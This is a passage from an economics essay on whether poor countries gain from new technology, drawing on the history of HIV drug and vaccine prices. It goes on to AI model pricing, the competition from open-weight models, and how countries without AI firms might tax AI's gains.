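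HIV drugs were expensive mainly because of patents, not because they were hard to make. India's 1970 patent law did not allow patents on medicines themselves, so Indian companies could make copies. In early 2001, one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug treatment for about $350 a year. The original manufacturers also cut their prices. Between June 2000 and September 2001, the brand-name price of a common combination fell from $10,439 to $727, according to *HIV Treatment as Prevention*. The medical charity MSF (2024) reports that by 2024 the lowest price of the standard adult treatment was $37 a year.

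Large buyers also helped lower prices. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment in many countries, invites generic manufacturers to compete for its orders, and it announced a 25 percent price cut from one round of tenders (Global Fund, 2023).

The prices of AIDS drugs fell years before most people got treatment. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* (2005) estimated that 6 million people could benefit immediately from the drugs and that 300,000 were receiving them. AIDS was then killing around 2 million people a year, most of them in Africa. After foreign donors began paying for treatment on a large scale, the number of people being treated in developing countries passed 5 million, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). That was well over a decade after the drugs became available in rich countries.

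The delay may be much shorter for lenacapavir, which prevents HIV with two injections a year. US regulators approved it for this use in 2025. It costs about $28,000 a year, but a $40 version should reach 120 countries by 2027, according to Africanews' *HIV prevention drug set to become vastly more affordable* (2025). Gilead, which owns the drug, has licensed six companies to make cheap copies without paying royalties, but it decides where they may sell them. Third World Network reports that the agreement leaves out important middle-income countries.

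Patients also need a working clinic to get cheap medicine. As US aid fell in the first half of 2025, 3.4 million fewer adults had an HIV test, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *HIV Market Report* (2025).

COVID-19 vaccines had a shorter adoption lag than any technology in Comin and Mestieri's data. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on December 8, 2020, and Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX 11 weeks later. But rich countries had bought up the early supply, so the difference in intensity of use was at first enormous.

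Governments had taken on much of the financial risk. The United States committed roughly $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and a first 100 million doses, and Germany gave BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, up to 375 million euros. The companies still owned the vaccines and negotiated the prices. Pfizer's first American contract came to $19.50 a dose. AstraZeneca had agreed with Oxford University to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic, usually for $3 to $5 a dose, and it also licensed an Indian company to produce it. The low price made the vaccine affordable, but countries whose orders were behind others still had to wait.

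A country with the right to copy a technology may still be unable to do so in time. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on COVID-19 products. Its members agreed to a much narrower measure in June 2022, when the worst shortages were over. Earlier permission might not have helped much with the newest vaccines, because few factories in poor countries had the equipment and experience to make them, and Pfizer's doses initially had to be stored at about −70°C.

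### Health caught up more than income

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy with national income at three points in the twentieth century. Life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries but hardly rose among rich ones, a relationship now called the Preston curve. The curve also moved upward over time, so life expectancy at a given national income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Preston attributed 75 to 90 percent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those decades to causes other than higher income, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malaria.

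The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries has narrowed a great deal. A child born in Mali in 1950 could expect to live about 30 years, compared with nearly 70 in Britain. The figures are now about 60 and 81, so the difference has fallen from roughly 40 years to 20. This is partly because life expectancy in rich countries cannot keep growing the way income can. Even so, Malians have gained about 30 years of life expectancy while remaining very poor, which is strong evidence that useful knowledge can help people whose economy does not catch up.

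Progress can also reverse. Life expectancy in South Africa fell by about nine years between 1990 and the mid-2000s because of AIDS, and recovered once treatment became widely available.

Incomes also began to converge in the last few years of the period that Comin and Mestieri studied. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, cited by Fink and colleagues, find that poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) estimate that income gaps narrowed by about 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, a rate at which halving a gap would take about a century. Some of the convergence had little to do with technology. High oil and metal prices helped many African and Latin American exporters, and growth in rich countries slowed after the 2008 financial crisis.

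Convergence has since weakened, and it is no longer safe to assume that poor countries in general are gaining on rich ones. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa has barely grown since commodity prices fell in 2014. The pandemic and higher interest rates then hurt countries with large debts. By the World Bank's count, about one in four developing economies was still poorer per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had recovered. But India and Vietnam, which together have well over a billion people, have continued to catch up.

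### When machines still needed workers

Foreign machines have displaced work in poor countries before. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750. Much of this was handmade cotton cloth. British mills then began making cloth far more cheaply and took over many of India's markets. By 1900, India's share of world manufacturing had fallen to about 2 percent, although much of that drop came from rapid growth elsewhere.

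But British machines still needed people to run them, which allowed Asian countries to compete again. Mills in Bombay and Osaka bought similar machinery and paid their workers much less than mills in Lancashire did. By the 1930s, Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain. The machines had made a Japanese worker's labor more valuable because she could produce far more cloth with them. Low wages in Osaka would have been no advantage if the mills had needed no workers.

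The Green Revolution also depended on people having somewhere better to work. In Gollin and colleagues' model,

growth in GDP per person ≈ share of workers in farming × (output per factory worker ÷ GDP per person) × growth in yields

If 60 percent of workers farm and a factory worker produces twice the country's GDP per person, a 10 percent rise in yields raises GDP per person by about 12 percent. In this model, people eat a fixed amount of food, so higher yields let fewer farmers feed everyone. The rest move to factories, where they produce more. Under full automation, machines would do the factory work more cheaply, and most of that gain would disappear. Food would be cheaper, but former farmers would need another source of income to buy it.

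Governments might also have less reason to help them. Rethink Priorities notes that institutions in many countries gradually improved because elites needed a productive workforce.

Improvements in health depend much less on what people's work is worth. A measles vaccine protects a child whether or not her parents have jobs, and AI might well produce more inventions of that kind. Such inventions have usually reached poor countries eventually. But before HIV treatment reached most of the people who needed it, its price had to fall by more than 90 percent, and foreign donors had to pay much of the remaining cost.

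## Who keeps the gains: AI suppliers or users abroad?

HIV drugs became affordable in Africa after Indian companies started copying them. Competition of this kind will strongly influence how AI affects countries that don't build it. The optimistic case requires the price of AI to fall close to the cost of running it, so that users keep most of its value. Pessimists, and people who think a poor country must own AI to gain from it, often assume that suppliers will keep charging much more than that.

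### What limits the price

Suppose a clinic in Ghana saves $10 each time an AI model organizes a patient's records, and running the model costs $1. If only one company has a model that can do the job, it can charge almost $10. If several equally good companies compete, the price falls toward $1 and the clinic keeps about $9.

In between, the clinic's best alternative limits the price. An open-weight model that makes more mistakes might save it $8, also at a cost of $1. The clinic would then gain $7 without paying any AI company, so nobody could charge it more than $3 for the better model. In general,

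highest price = cost of the alternative + extra value of the better model

An open-weight model can therefore help people who never use it. The limit on prices is weaker if changing suppliers is expensive. If moving its records would cost the clinic $2 per patient, the supplier could charge $5. The World Bank sees this risk in companies that sell chips, cloud computing and models together. Their customers may pay less because only one company adds a markup, but can also find it hard to leave.

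Suppliers may also charge different customers different prices, which can help poor customers. At a worldwide price of $3, a clinic in Mali that would save only $2 by using AI would not buy it, while a price of $1.50 would benefit both the clinic and the supplier. But a supplier that knows what each customer would pay can also take nearly all the gain, for example by charging an employer 90 percent of the wages that AI saves. It could do that only until a rival offered to charge 50 percent.

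### What American innovators kept

Most innovators have kept very little of the value they created. Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that American innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to other people, mainly through lower prices.

Nordhaus inferred this share from profits. If innovators kept much of what their inventions saved, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows quickly. In American businesses outside farming they rose only slightly, which implied that innovators kept about 7 percent of the savings in the first year. Nordhaus then assumed, in line with data on patent renewals, that this advantage shrank by 20 percent a year as rivals imitated the invention or made something better. The benefit to everyone else lasts much longer. In simplified form,

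share kept = first-year share × (r − g) ÷ (r − g + d)

where r is the discount rate (10 percent), g is economic growth (3 percent) and d is the yearly loss of advantage (20 percent). A first-year share of 7 percent gives 1.8 percent. The average of Nordhaus's eight main estimates is closer to 8.3 percent, which gives the published 2.2. Other assumptions produced results between 1.3 and 3.3 percent.

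The estimate covers only profits above a normal return on investment. If a company spends $100 billion on data centers and earns a normal return of 10 percent, its investors receive $10 billion a year, and Nordhaus would count none of it. The share of gains that companies keep also varies widely between industries. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial share while their patents last, whereas farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits. Nordhaus could not separate out innovations that crossed borders, and he did not know whether this made the estimate too high or too low.

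The paper used the estimate to question the dot-com boom, when shares in new technology companies rose by close to $5.8 trillion in five years. If those companies captured 7 percent of the gains from faster innovation, an increase of about $410 billion would have been justified. One reason to doubt the larger increase was that information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once required scholars, editors and a major publishing effort, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free.

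### Could AI companies keep more?

AI companies might start with a much larger share, because so few can train a frontier model, but a high initial price matters much less if rivals catch up quickly. If these companies captured half the value in the first year and lost 20 percent of their advantage annually, they would keep 13 percent of the value overall. They would keep 29 percent if they lost only 5 percent of their advantage a year, and 5 percent if they lost two-thirds of it a year.

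Faster innovation could also increase profits without any change in how much each innovator keeps. In Nordhaus' model, the extra profit as a share of costs is

first-year share × h ÷ (d − h)

where h is annual productivity growth. With a first-year share of 7 percent and d at 20 percent, extra profit is about 0.4 percent of costs when productivity grows by 1 percent a year. When it grows by 10 percent, extra profit is 7 percent of costs, because there are always many recent inventions that rivals have not yet copied. A record from decades of slow growth is therefore a weak guide to a post-labor economy.

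### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of math, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026) gives an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a hard science exam for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, another OpenAI model did about as well for $0.0004. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries did.

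Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

A user's bill may not fall even when posted prices do. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering and so use far more tokens.

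These findings apply to different customers. A school in Accra that wants a model to mark arithmetic can use the cheapest one that does it well, and will soon pay almost nothing. A software company in Bangalore has to keep up with competitors that use the best models. It gets better work for its money but may not spend less.

Suppliers can also keep high profit margins as prices fall. If the cost of an answer drops from 10 cents to 1 cent and the price from 20 cents to 2, the user pays a tenth as much, and the supplier still keeps half of the price as profit.

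### How close are the free alternatives?

The gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary models for sale is better evidence about future profits. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

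Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, but the gap is larger on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar one in cybersecurity. DeepSeek V4 looked roughly equal to leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI, a US government testing center, ran tests it had committed to in advance, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out. CAISI put V4 eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

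Even an eight-month delay is short compared with the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. Most clinics and schools could do nearly as well with the best model from several months earlier, so suppliers cannot charge them much more for the latest one. The delay matters more in fraud detection and cyberdefense, where criminals may have newer tools than their victims, as the World Bank points out. It would also matter more if AI progress sped up, because models would then improve more each month.

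*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' worry that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. In Digital Watch's account of the CAISI results, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than a small OpenAI model, depending on the task. Users gain whether the cheaper models are open or come from the leading companies, since competition pushes prices down in both cases.

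### Will companies keep giving models away?

The share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank. Models count as notable if they were the best of their time, had many users or citations, or were historically important. The decline is a bad sign, but the quality of the best open model matters more than the share, because one excellent free model would do more to hold down prices than twenty mediocre ones.

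Companies tend to release technology when the release earns them more in a related business than it costs them in the original one. A cloud company, for instance, may give away a model to sell more computing power. This incentive can disappear, and Meta, after releasing several strong open models, kept its newer Muse Spark proprietary. Companies can also become more open, as Amazon did when it released Ergo.

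Much of the supply of open-weight models now comes from China. In August 2026, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Countries that build no frontier AI therefore depend heavily on China continuing to allow such releases. American policy is also a risk, as Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in summer 2026 before deciding against it. Governments have a serious reason to consider limits, since Epoch AI found that a Chinese open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

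Models that are already public would remain available but gradually become outdated. Their age would matter little for math tutoring but a great deal for detecting bank fraud.

### Profits from chips and cloud computing

Users of a free model still have to pay for the computing power to run it. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure or computing power as a difficulty with open models, making it the most common one. The best model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index. But smaller models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

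If models became free, much of the profit might therefore move to the owners of chips and data centers. The finances of AI companies suggest that some of it already has. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, according to its securities filing of November 2026, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Nvidia, which designs most leading AI chips, kept more than half of its revenue as net profit in the year to January 2025.

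Investors are covering AI companies' losses in the hope of large profits later, and some of the people who benefit are foreigners using free chatbots. If the investors lose patience, prices could rise. DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026. Anyone with enough chips can run its open models and charge less, so a lasting increase would suggest that computing power had become scarce.

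The chip companies' advantage may not last either. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are spending heavily on their own chips. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each machine costs $220 million or more, so new competitors cannot appear quickly.

### Access that money cannot buy

A low price does not help a country that cannot get the technology. The leading companies use unreleased models internally, and Raschka notes that these may have reached a given score well before public models did. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. This secrecy makes sense, but it leaves countries such as Brazil and Kenya dependent on others to warn them.

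Companies also decide where to sell. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, lists restrictions by country among the barriers poorer countries face, along with high prices and poor support for local languages. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran.

Governments restrict chips as well. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped purchases by most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the limits took effect, but the episode showed that friendly countries could also lose access. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded the controls by moving $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But a hospital in Lusaka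 could hardly rely on smugglers, and it would need either chips or a foreign cloud company to run an open-weight model on a large scale.

### Who uses AI, and for what

People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the global South. Murugan and colleagues compared several companies' usage data with their own measure of how exposed each country's jobs are to AI, which is 0.37 in Luxembourg and 0.14 in Burundi. Across countries, a difference of that size is associated with a gap of about 43 percentage points in the share of people using AI, according to Microsoft's data, and with more than 200 times as much use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person.

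Claude is only one product, so the second number does not describe AI use as a whole. But it shows that a count of people who have tried AI can hide very large differences in how much they use it. The kind of work people do explains much of the pattern. Office and knowledge jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

Personal use of AI can improve people's lives without increasing what they produce. OpenAI researchers found that about 73 percent of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. A farmer who asks about her child's fever benefits as much as an American parent would, but the answer doesn't increase her harvest.

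Productive use is harder to measure. The World Bank finds that firms in the developing countries it surveyed are now as likely as American firms to use AI at all, but the gaps are wider for more complex uses, and small firms are behind large ones. Some middle-income countries do well on more demanding measures. India has more AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than any rich country except the United States, partly because its population is large.

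### What lower prices can do for a household

If 30 percent of a household's spending halves in price, its cost of living falls by 15 percent. A 15 percent loss of income cancels the gain. For a household that keeps buying the same things,

loss of income that cancels the gain = share of spending affected × fall in price

Even if those goods became free, the household would be worse off if it lost more than 30 percent of its income. Many garment workers could lose far more than that if robots took over sewing.

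The gains to users also depend on how much of their savings suppliers pass on. If AI halves the cost of making something but sellers pass on only half of the saving, the price falls by 25 percent and the cost of living by 7.5 percent. Klinova similarly argues that producers in markets without enough competition may keep what AI saves them.

The affected share of spending is probably well below 30 percent for very poor families, who often spend more than half their money on food. If a family spends 5 percent on phone service and other things that software makes cheaper, making them all free would compensate for only a 5 percent loss of income. This calculation leaves out services that the family could never afford. A mother who has never paid for a doctor might value free medical advice very highly, even though it saves her no money.

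### Why roads, housing, power and land stay expensive

Klinova observes that phones and mobile internet have become cheap enough to be common in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. A factory in Shenzhen can ship phones to those villages, but sewers have to be built there.

Software is a small part of the cost of physical things such as roads. Suppose design and supervision make up 10 percent of the cost of a road in Zambia. If AI did all of that for free, the road would be 10 percent cheaper, but it would still need gravel, bitumen, fuel, machinery and people to lay it. Robots might eventually lay roads, but they would save less in Zambia than in Norway because Zambian wages are much lower.

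The price of electricity depends on the cost of borrowing as well as on technology. A country can import solar panels, but it has to pay for them years before customers have paid for the power. Repaying a $1,000 loan for an installation over 25 years costs $71 a year at 5 percent interest and $155 at 15 percent. Better software would not close that gap unless lenders came to see the project as safer because of it.

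If full automation meant that robots could mine the materials, build more robots and work for little more than the cost of energy, a house might eventually cost very little to build. But nobody could make more land in central Nairobi, so part of what residents saved on other things could go to landlords as higher rents, as in Song's model. People who no longer had to live near a job could move somewhere cheaper, but they would still want water, electricity and a clinic.

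A villager can buy her own phone, but her government has to raise the money for a sewer or a road.

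## Can countries without AI companies tax the gains?

A government needs tax revenue to build sewers and roads, and the companies that gain most from AI may be abroad. International tax rules date from a time when a business usually needed a local branch to serve foreign customers, but an AI company can serve them without one.

### Where a company pays tax on its profit

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office, a factory or an agent who signs contracts for it. The rule goes back to the League of Nations in the 1920s. A German carmaker with a plant in South Africa pays South African tax on the plant's profit. But an American AI company with no staff or premises in South Africa could sell subscriptions to a million South Africans over the internet and owe South Africa nothing on the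 profit. South Africa would be the source country, where the customer or the activity is, but the company's home country would have the right to tax the profit. *Position* notes that technology companies often move their software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, so the home country may not collect much either.

A data center can count as a permanent establishment if the AI company controls it. The host country can then tax only the profit the data center itself earns, which may be a small markup on its running costs.

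Not every pair of countries has an income tax treaty. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, have none with the United States, so their own laws determine what American companies owe them. Both countries still have to collect the money from companies with no local bank account or office to seize.

### What a government loses when wages shrink

Rich countries collect about a third of GDP in taxes, and roughly half of that comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. Low-income countries collect about 13 percent of GDP. In Africa, taxes on goods and services bring in around half of tax revenue, and personal income tax less than a fifth. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that taxes are harder to raise in poor countries because so many people work informally.

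This gives poor countries some protection, since the treasury loses no income tax when a street vendor who never paid it loses her customers. But the few people who do pay it include bank clerks and call-center agents, whose work AI can do most easily. Sales tax revenue also depends on wages, because people who lose their pay buy less.

Suppose a firm in Nairobi replaces $300 of local wages with $100 of imported AI. If the tax on wages is 20 percent, the state loses $60. The firm's profit rises by $200, and a 30 percent profit tax brings the $60 back. Value-added tax (VAT) makes no difference, because the firm owes VAT on the imported service but deducts the same amount from the VAT it collects from its own customers. In general,

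change in revenue = profit tax rate × (wages − cost of AI) − wage tax rate × wages

At these rates, the state breaks even if the AI costs a third of the wages it replaces. It loses money if the AI costs more and gains if it costs less. This assumes the firm reports the extra profit in the country and pays tax on it.

| What happens | Wage tax | Profit tax | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local firm pays $100 for AI | −$60 | +$60 | $0 |
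| A local firm pays $200 for AI | −$60 | +$30 | −$30 |
| A local firm pays $100 for AI but has a tax holiday | −$60 | $0 | −$60 |
| A foreign client automates the work at home | −$60 | $0 | −$60 |

The last row is the most worrying for the Philippines. If an American insurer replaces a call center in Manila with software, the extra profit is in the United States. The Philippines loses the tax on both the agents' wages and the call center's profit, so its true loss is more than $60.

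Kenya may also be unable to tax the extra profit in the first row. If the Nairobi firm belongs to a foreign group, its parent company can charge it $200 for the use of a brand or some software, and the extra profit leaves Kenya. If rival firms adopt the same AI, competition may force them all to cut prices by the $200 they save. Kenyan customers then gain, but there is no extra profit to tax. VAT doesn't make up the difference, because customers pay less VAT on the firm's services and more on whatever they buy with the savings. The state recovers the lost revenue only if that spending creates taxable wages or profits elsewhere in Kenya.

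New international tax rules that let Kenya tax the AI company as well would matter most if AI companies keep most of the gains. If the AI costs $70 to provide, the supplier earns $30 on the $100 sale, and a 30 percent tax on that profit would raise $9. If the supplier has little competition and charges $250, it earns $180, and the same tax would raise $54. Kenya would then collect only $15 from the local firm, whose profit would rise by just $50. If competition makes AI cheap, most of the gain stays with local firms and their customers, whom Kenya can already tax.

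### Taxing the AI bill

A country could also tax purchases of AI instead of profits. To recover the whole $60 from the firm's $100 AI bill, it would need a rate of 60 percent. If the bill fell to $10, it would need a rate of 600 percent. The table shows that actual and proposed rates are much lower. Its rates for withholding tax, customs duty and token tax are illustrative.

| Tax | Yield on the firm's $100 AI bill | Status in late 2026 |
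|---|---|---|
| VAT at 16% | $0, because the firm deducts it | In force in many countries |
| Digital services tax at 3% | $3, if the law covers AI | In force in more than a dozen countries, under US threat |
| Withholding tax at 10% | $10 | Common, but treaties often limit it |
| Customs duty at 10% | $10 | No worldwide ban since March 2026 |
| Token tax at 10% | $0, because business use is exempt | A proposal |

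VAT on imported services is the easiest tax to collect from consumers. The foreign supplier registers with the tax authority, adds the tax to the customer's bill and sends it to the government. A Kenyan who subscribes to a chatbot for $20 a month pays another $3.20 in VAT, but free chatbots raise no revenue, however much people use them. Indonesia collected about $500 million in VAT from foreign digital companies in 2024, or less than $2 per resident, and added OpenAI to its list of collectors in late 2025. Some businesses, such as banks, clinics and unregistered shops, also bear the tax because they usually cannot deduct the VAT on what they buy.

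A digital services tax takes a percentage of a large company's revenue from certain online services in a country. Britain's 2 percent tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, less than 0.1 percent of the country's total tax revenue. France's 3 percent tax raises a similar amount. The British tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary subscription to an AI model. Kenya taxes foreign digital companies more broadly. It treats 10 percent of their Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that profit at 30 percent, which comes to 3 percent of sales.

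A tax on revenue raises money even when a company reports a loss, as the leading AI developers often do. But because it ignores profit, it can be a heavy burden on companies with low profit margins. A 3 percent tax takes 10 percent of the profit of a company that makes $30 in profit on every $100 of sales, and 60 percent of the profit of one that makes $5.

With a withholding tax, the local customer deducts the tax before paying the foreign supplier. The Nairobi firm would send $90 to the AI company and $10 to the tax authority. This is practical because the government only has to audit the local firm, but it doesn't work for consumers who pay by credit card. A powerful supplier may also insist on receiving its full $100, in which case the firm pays $111 and bears the tax itself. Treaties often cap withholding taxes or limit them to royalties and technical fees, and lawyers can argue for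 years about whether a software subscription counts as either. The United Nations' model treaty has included an optional clause for automated digital services since 2021, with a suggested rate of 3 or 4 percent.

### The threat of American tariffs

On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). His main target was Europe, where several governments were preparing such taxes. Poland's digital affairs minister replied that work on the country's bill would continue (Trela, *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*, 2026).

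Trump may not have the legal power to do this quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the individual tariffs he had imposed on nearly every country under an emergency law. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under another law, which allows at most 15 percent for 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits higher tariffs but requires an investigation first. In 2021 the US government used Section 301 to prepare 25 percent tariffs on some goods from six countries with digital services taxes, including India and Turkey, and then suspended them.

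US threats have worked against digital taxes even without tariffs. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and gave up an expected C$7 billion in revenue over five years. India abolished its 6 percent tax on online advertising that spring while negotiating with Washington.

A country that sells a lot to Americans could lose far more from retaliatory US tariffs than it would gain from a digital tax. Bangladesh exports about $8 billion of goods a year to the United States, mostly clothing. If Bangladeshis spent $200 million a year on American AI, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 million, too little to justify risking the garment industry. Mali sells very little to the United States, so a tariff would hardly hurt it, but it also buys too little AI for a digital tax to raise much.

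The United States has also written these limits into trade deals. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2026) cites an analysis of recent US tariff agreements with nine partners. According to that analysis, the US sought commitments on digital services taxes and other digital rules by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, without offering to open its own market in return.

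### Customs duties on data

From 1998 until March 2026, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They renewed this moratorium about every two years, apart from two brief lapses. Few products crossed borders electronically in 1998, so members gave up little revenue. Since then, films, books and software that countries once taxed as physical imports have moved online, and developing countries, which depend more on customs revenue, have become less willing to renew the moratorium.

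At the ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, the United States wanted to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking a deal that 164 members had accepted. The moratorium expired. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, met in October without settling the matter, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

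Many countries have given up the right to charge such duties. Sixty-seven WTO members plan to apply an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans the duties among themselves, and 23 members made a similar promise to one another in May. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan object to the use of WTO staff and institutions for the larger agreement because the full membership has not approved it, and that the United States also says it is not a WTO agreement. The United States prefers to get the same promise in bilateral deals.

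WTO members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. Some developing countries thought it exempted only the signal that carries a film, so a country could still charge duty on the film itself. Most rich countries, and some developing ones, thought it exempted both. Several of the new agreements adopt the broader reading, which would presumably exempt an AI model's answers too.

For a country that imports AI, a customs duty has one advantage over VAT, which is that businesses cannot deduct it. But customs officers, who are used to physical goods, would have to decide when an AI model's answer enters the country, what it is worth and where it comes from. The model might be American, the data center in Malaysia and the seller Irish. Indonesia went furthest in preparing for such duties. It created a customs category for software and other digital goods in 2018 but set the rate at zero, and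 it has since promised the United States that it would remove the category.

The money at stake is also uncertain. One estimate from the UN's trade agency put developing countries' lost revenue at about $10 billion a year, while other economists think it is a small fraction of 1 percent of government revenue. Supporters of the ban argue that duties would raise costs for every local firm that uses foreign software, and that VAT raises money with less damage. Jose reports the reply that many developing countries lack strong tax systems and would rather charge customs duties. Some cannot afford the subsidies that rich countries use, so they also want duties to protect young local technology firms.

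### Three attempts at a global agreement

The OECD has led talks on two reforms since the late 2010s. Pillar One would have given source countries a share of the profits of roughly the 100 largest and most profitable multinationals, even where those companies had no permanent establishment. It would have covered companies with more than 20 billion euros in revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. Countries would have divided a quarter of each company's profit above that margin according to its sales in each country.

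If a company had $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, the first $10 billion of profit would stay under the old rules. The countries where its customers are could tax a quarter of the other $20 billion, or $5 billion. A country with 0.2 percent of the company's sales could tax $10 million of profit, which at 30 percent would bring in $3 million. The OECD estimated that the reform would raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year worldwide. The reform would have collected nothing from a loss-making AI company like Anthropic, even though Anthropic's revenue is now well above the threshold.

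The treaty could take effect only if the countries where most of these multinationals have their headquarters ratified it, which in practice gave the United States a veto. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and Trump rejected the wider deal on his first day back in office in 2025. Jose describes the talks as stalled. The treaty had appealed to Washington partly because other countries would abolish their digital services taxes in exchange.

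Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on multinationals with more than 750 million euros in revenue, and many countries have adopted it. If a multinational pays less than 15 percent on its profit in one country, other countries where it operates can collect the difference. In January 2026, the more than 140 countries in the OECD-led talks agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect the difference, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. The exemption covers most of the companies that build frontier AI outside China.

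A country can still charge American groups the 15 percent minimum tax on profit they report there. This helps governments that used to attract factories with tax holidays, because a multinational gains less from a zero rate if it has to pay the minimum somewhere anyway. But the tax raises nothing from a company that sells AI to the country's citizens and reports no profit there.

Developing countries, led by the African group, have moved the argument to the United Nations, where they have more votes. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms for negotiating a tax convention by 119 votes to 9. An accompanying protocol is meant to cover cross-border services in a digital economy, and many developing countries want it to let a country tax income earned there by foreign service providers with no physical presence in the country. The United States walked out of the talks in February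 2025. Negotiators are supposed to finish in 2027. If the United States stays out, the convention could still change how Kenya taxes services from Britain or India, but it would not bind the country where most AI companies are.

### A tax on tokens

*Position* proposes a tax designed for AI. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token (a word fragment), and they would owe the government a percentage of that charge. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies below a revenue threshold would also be exempt.

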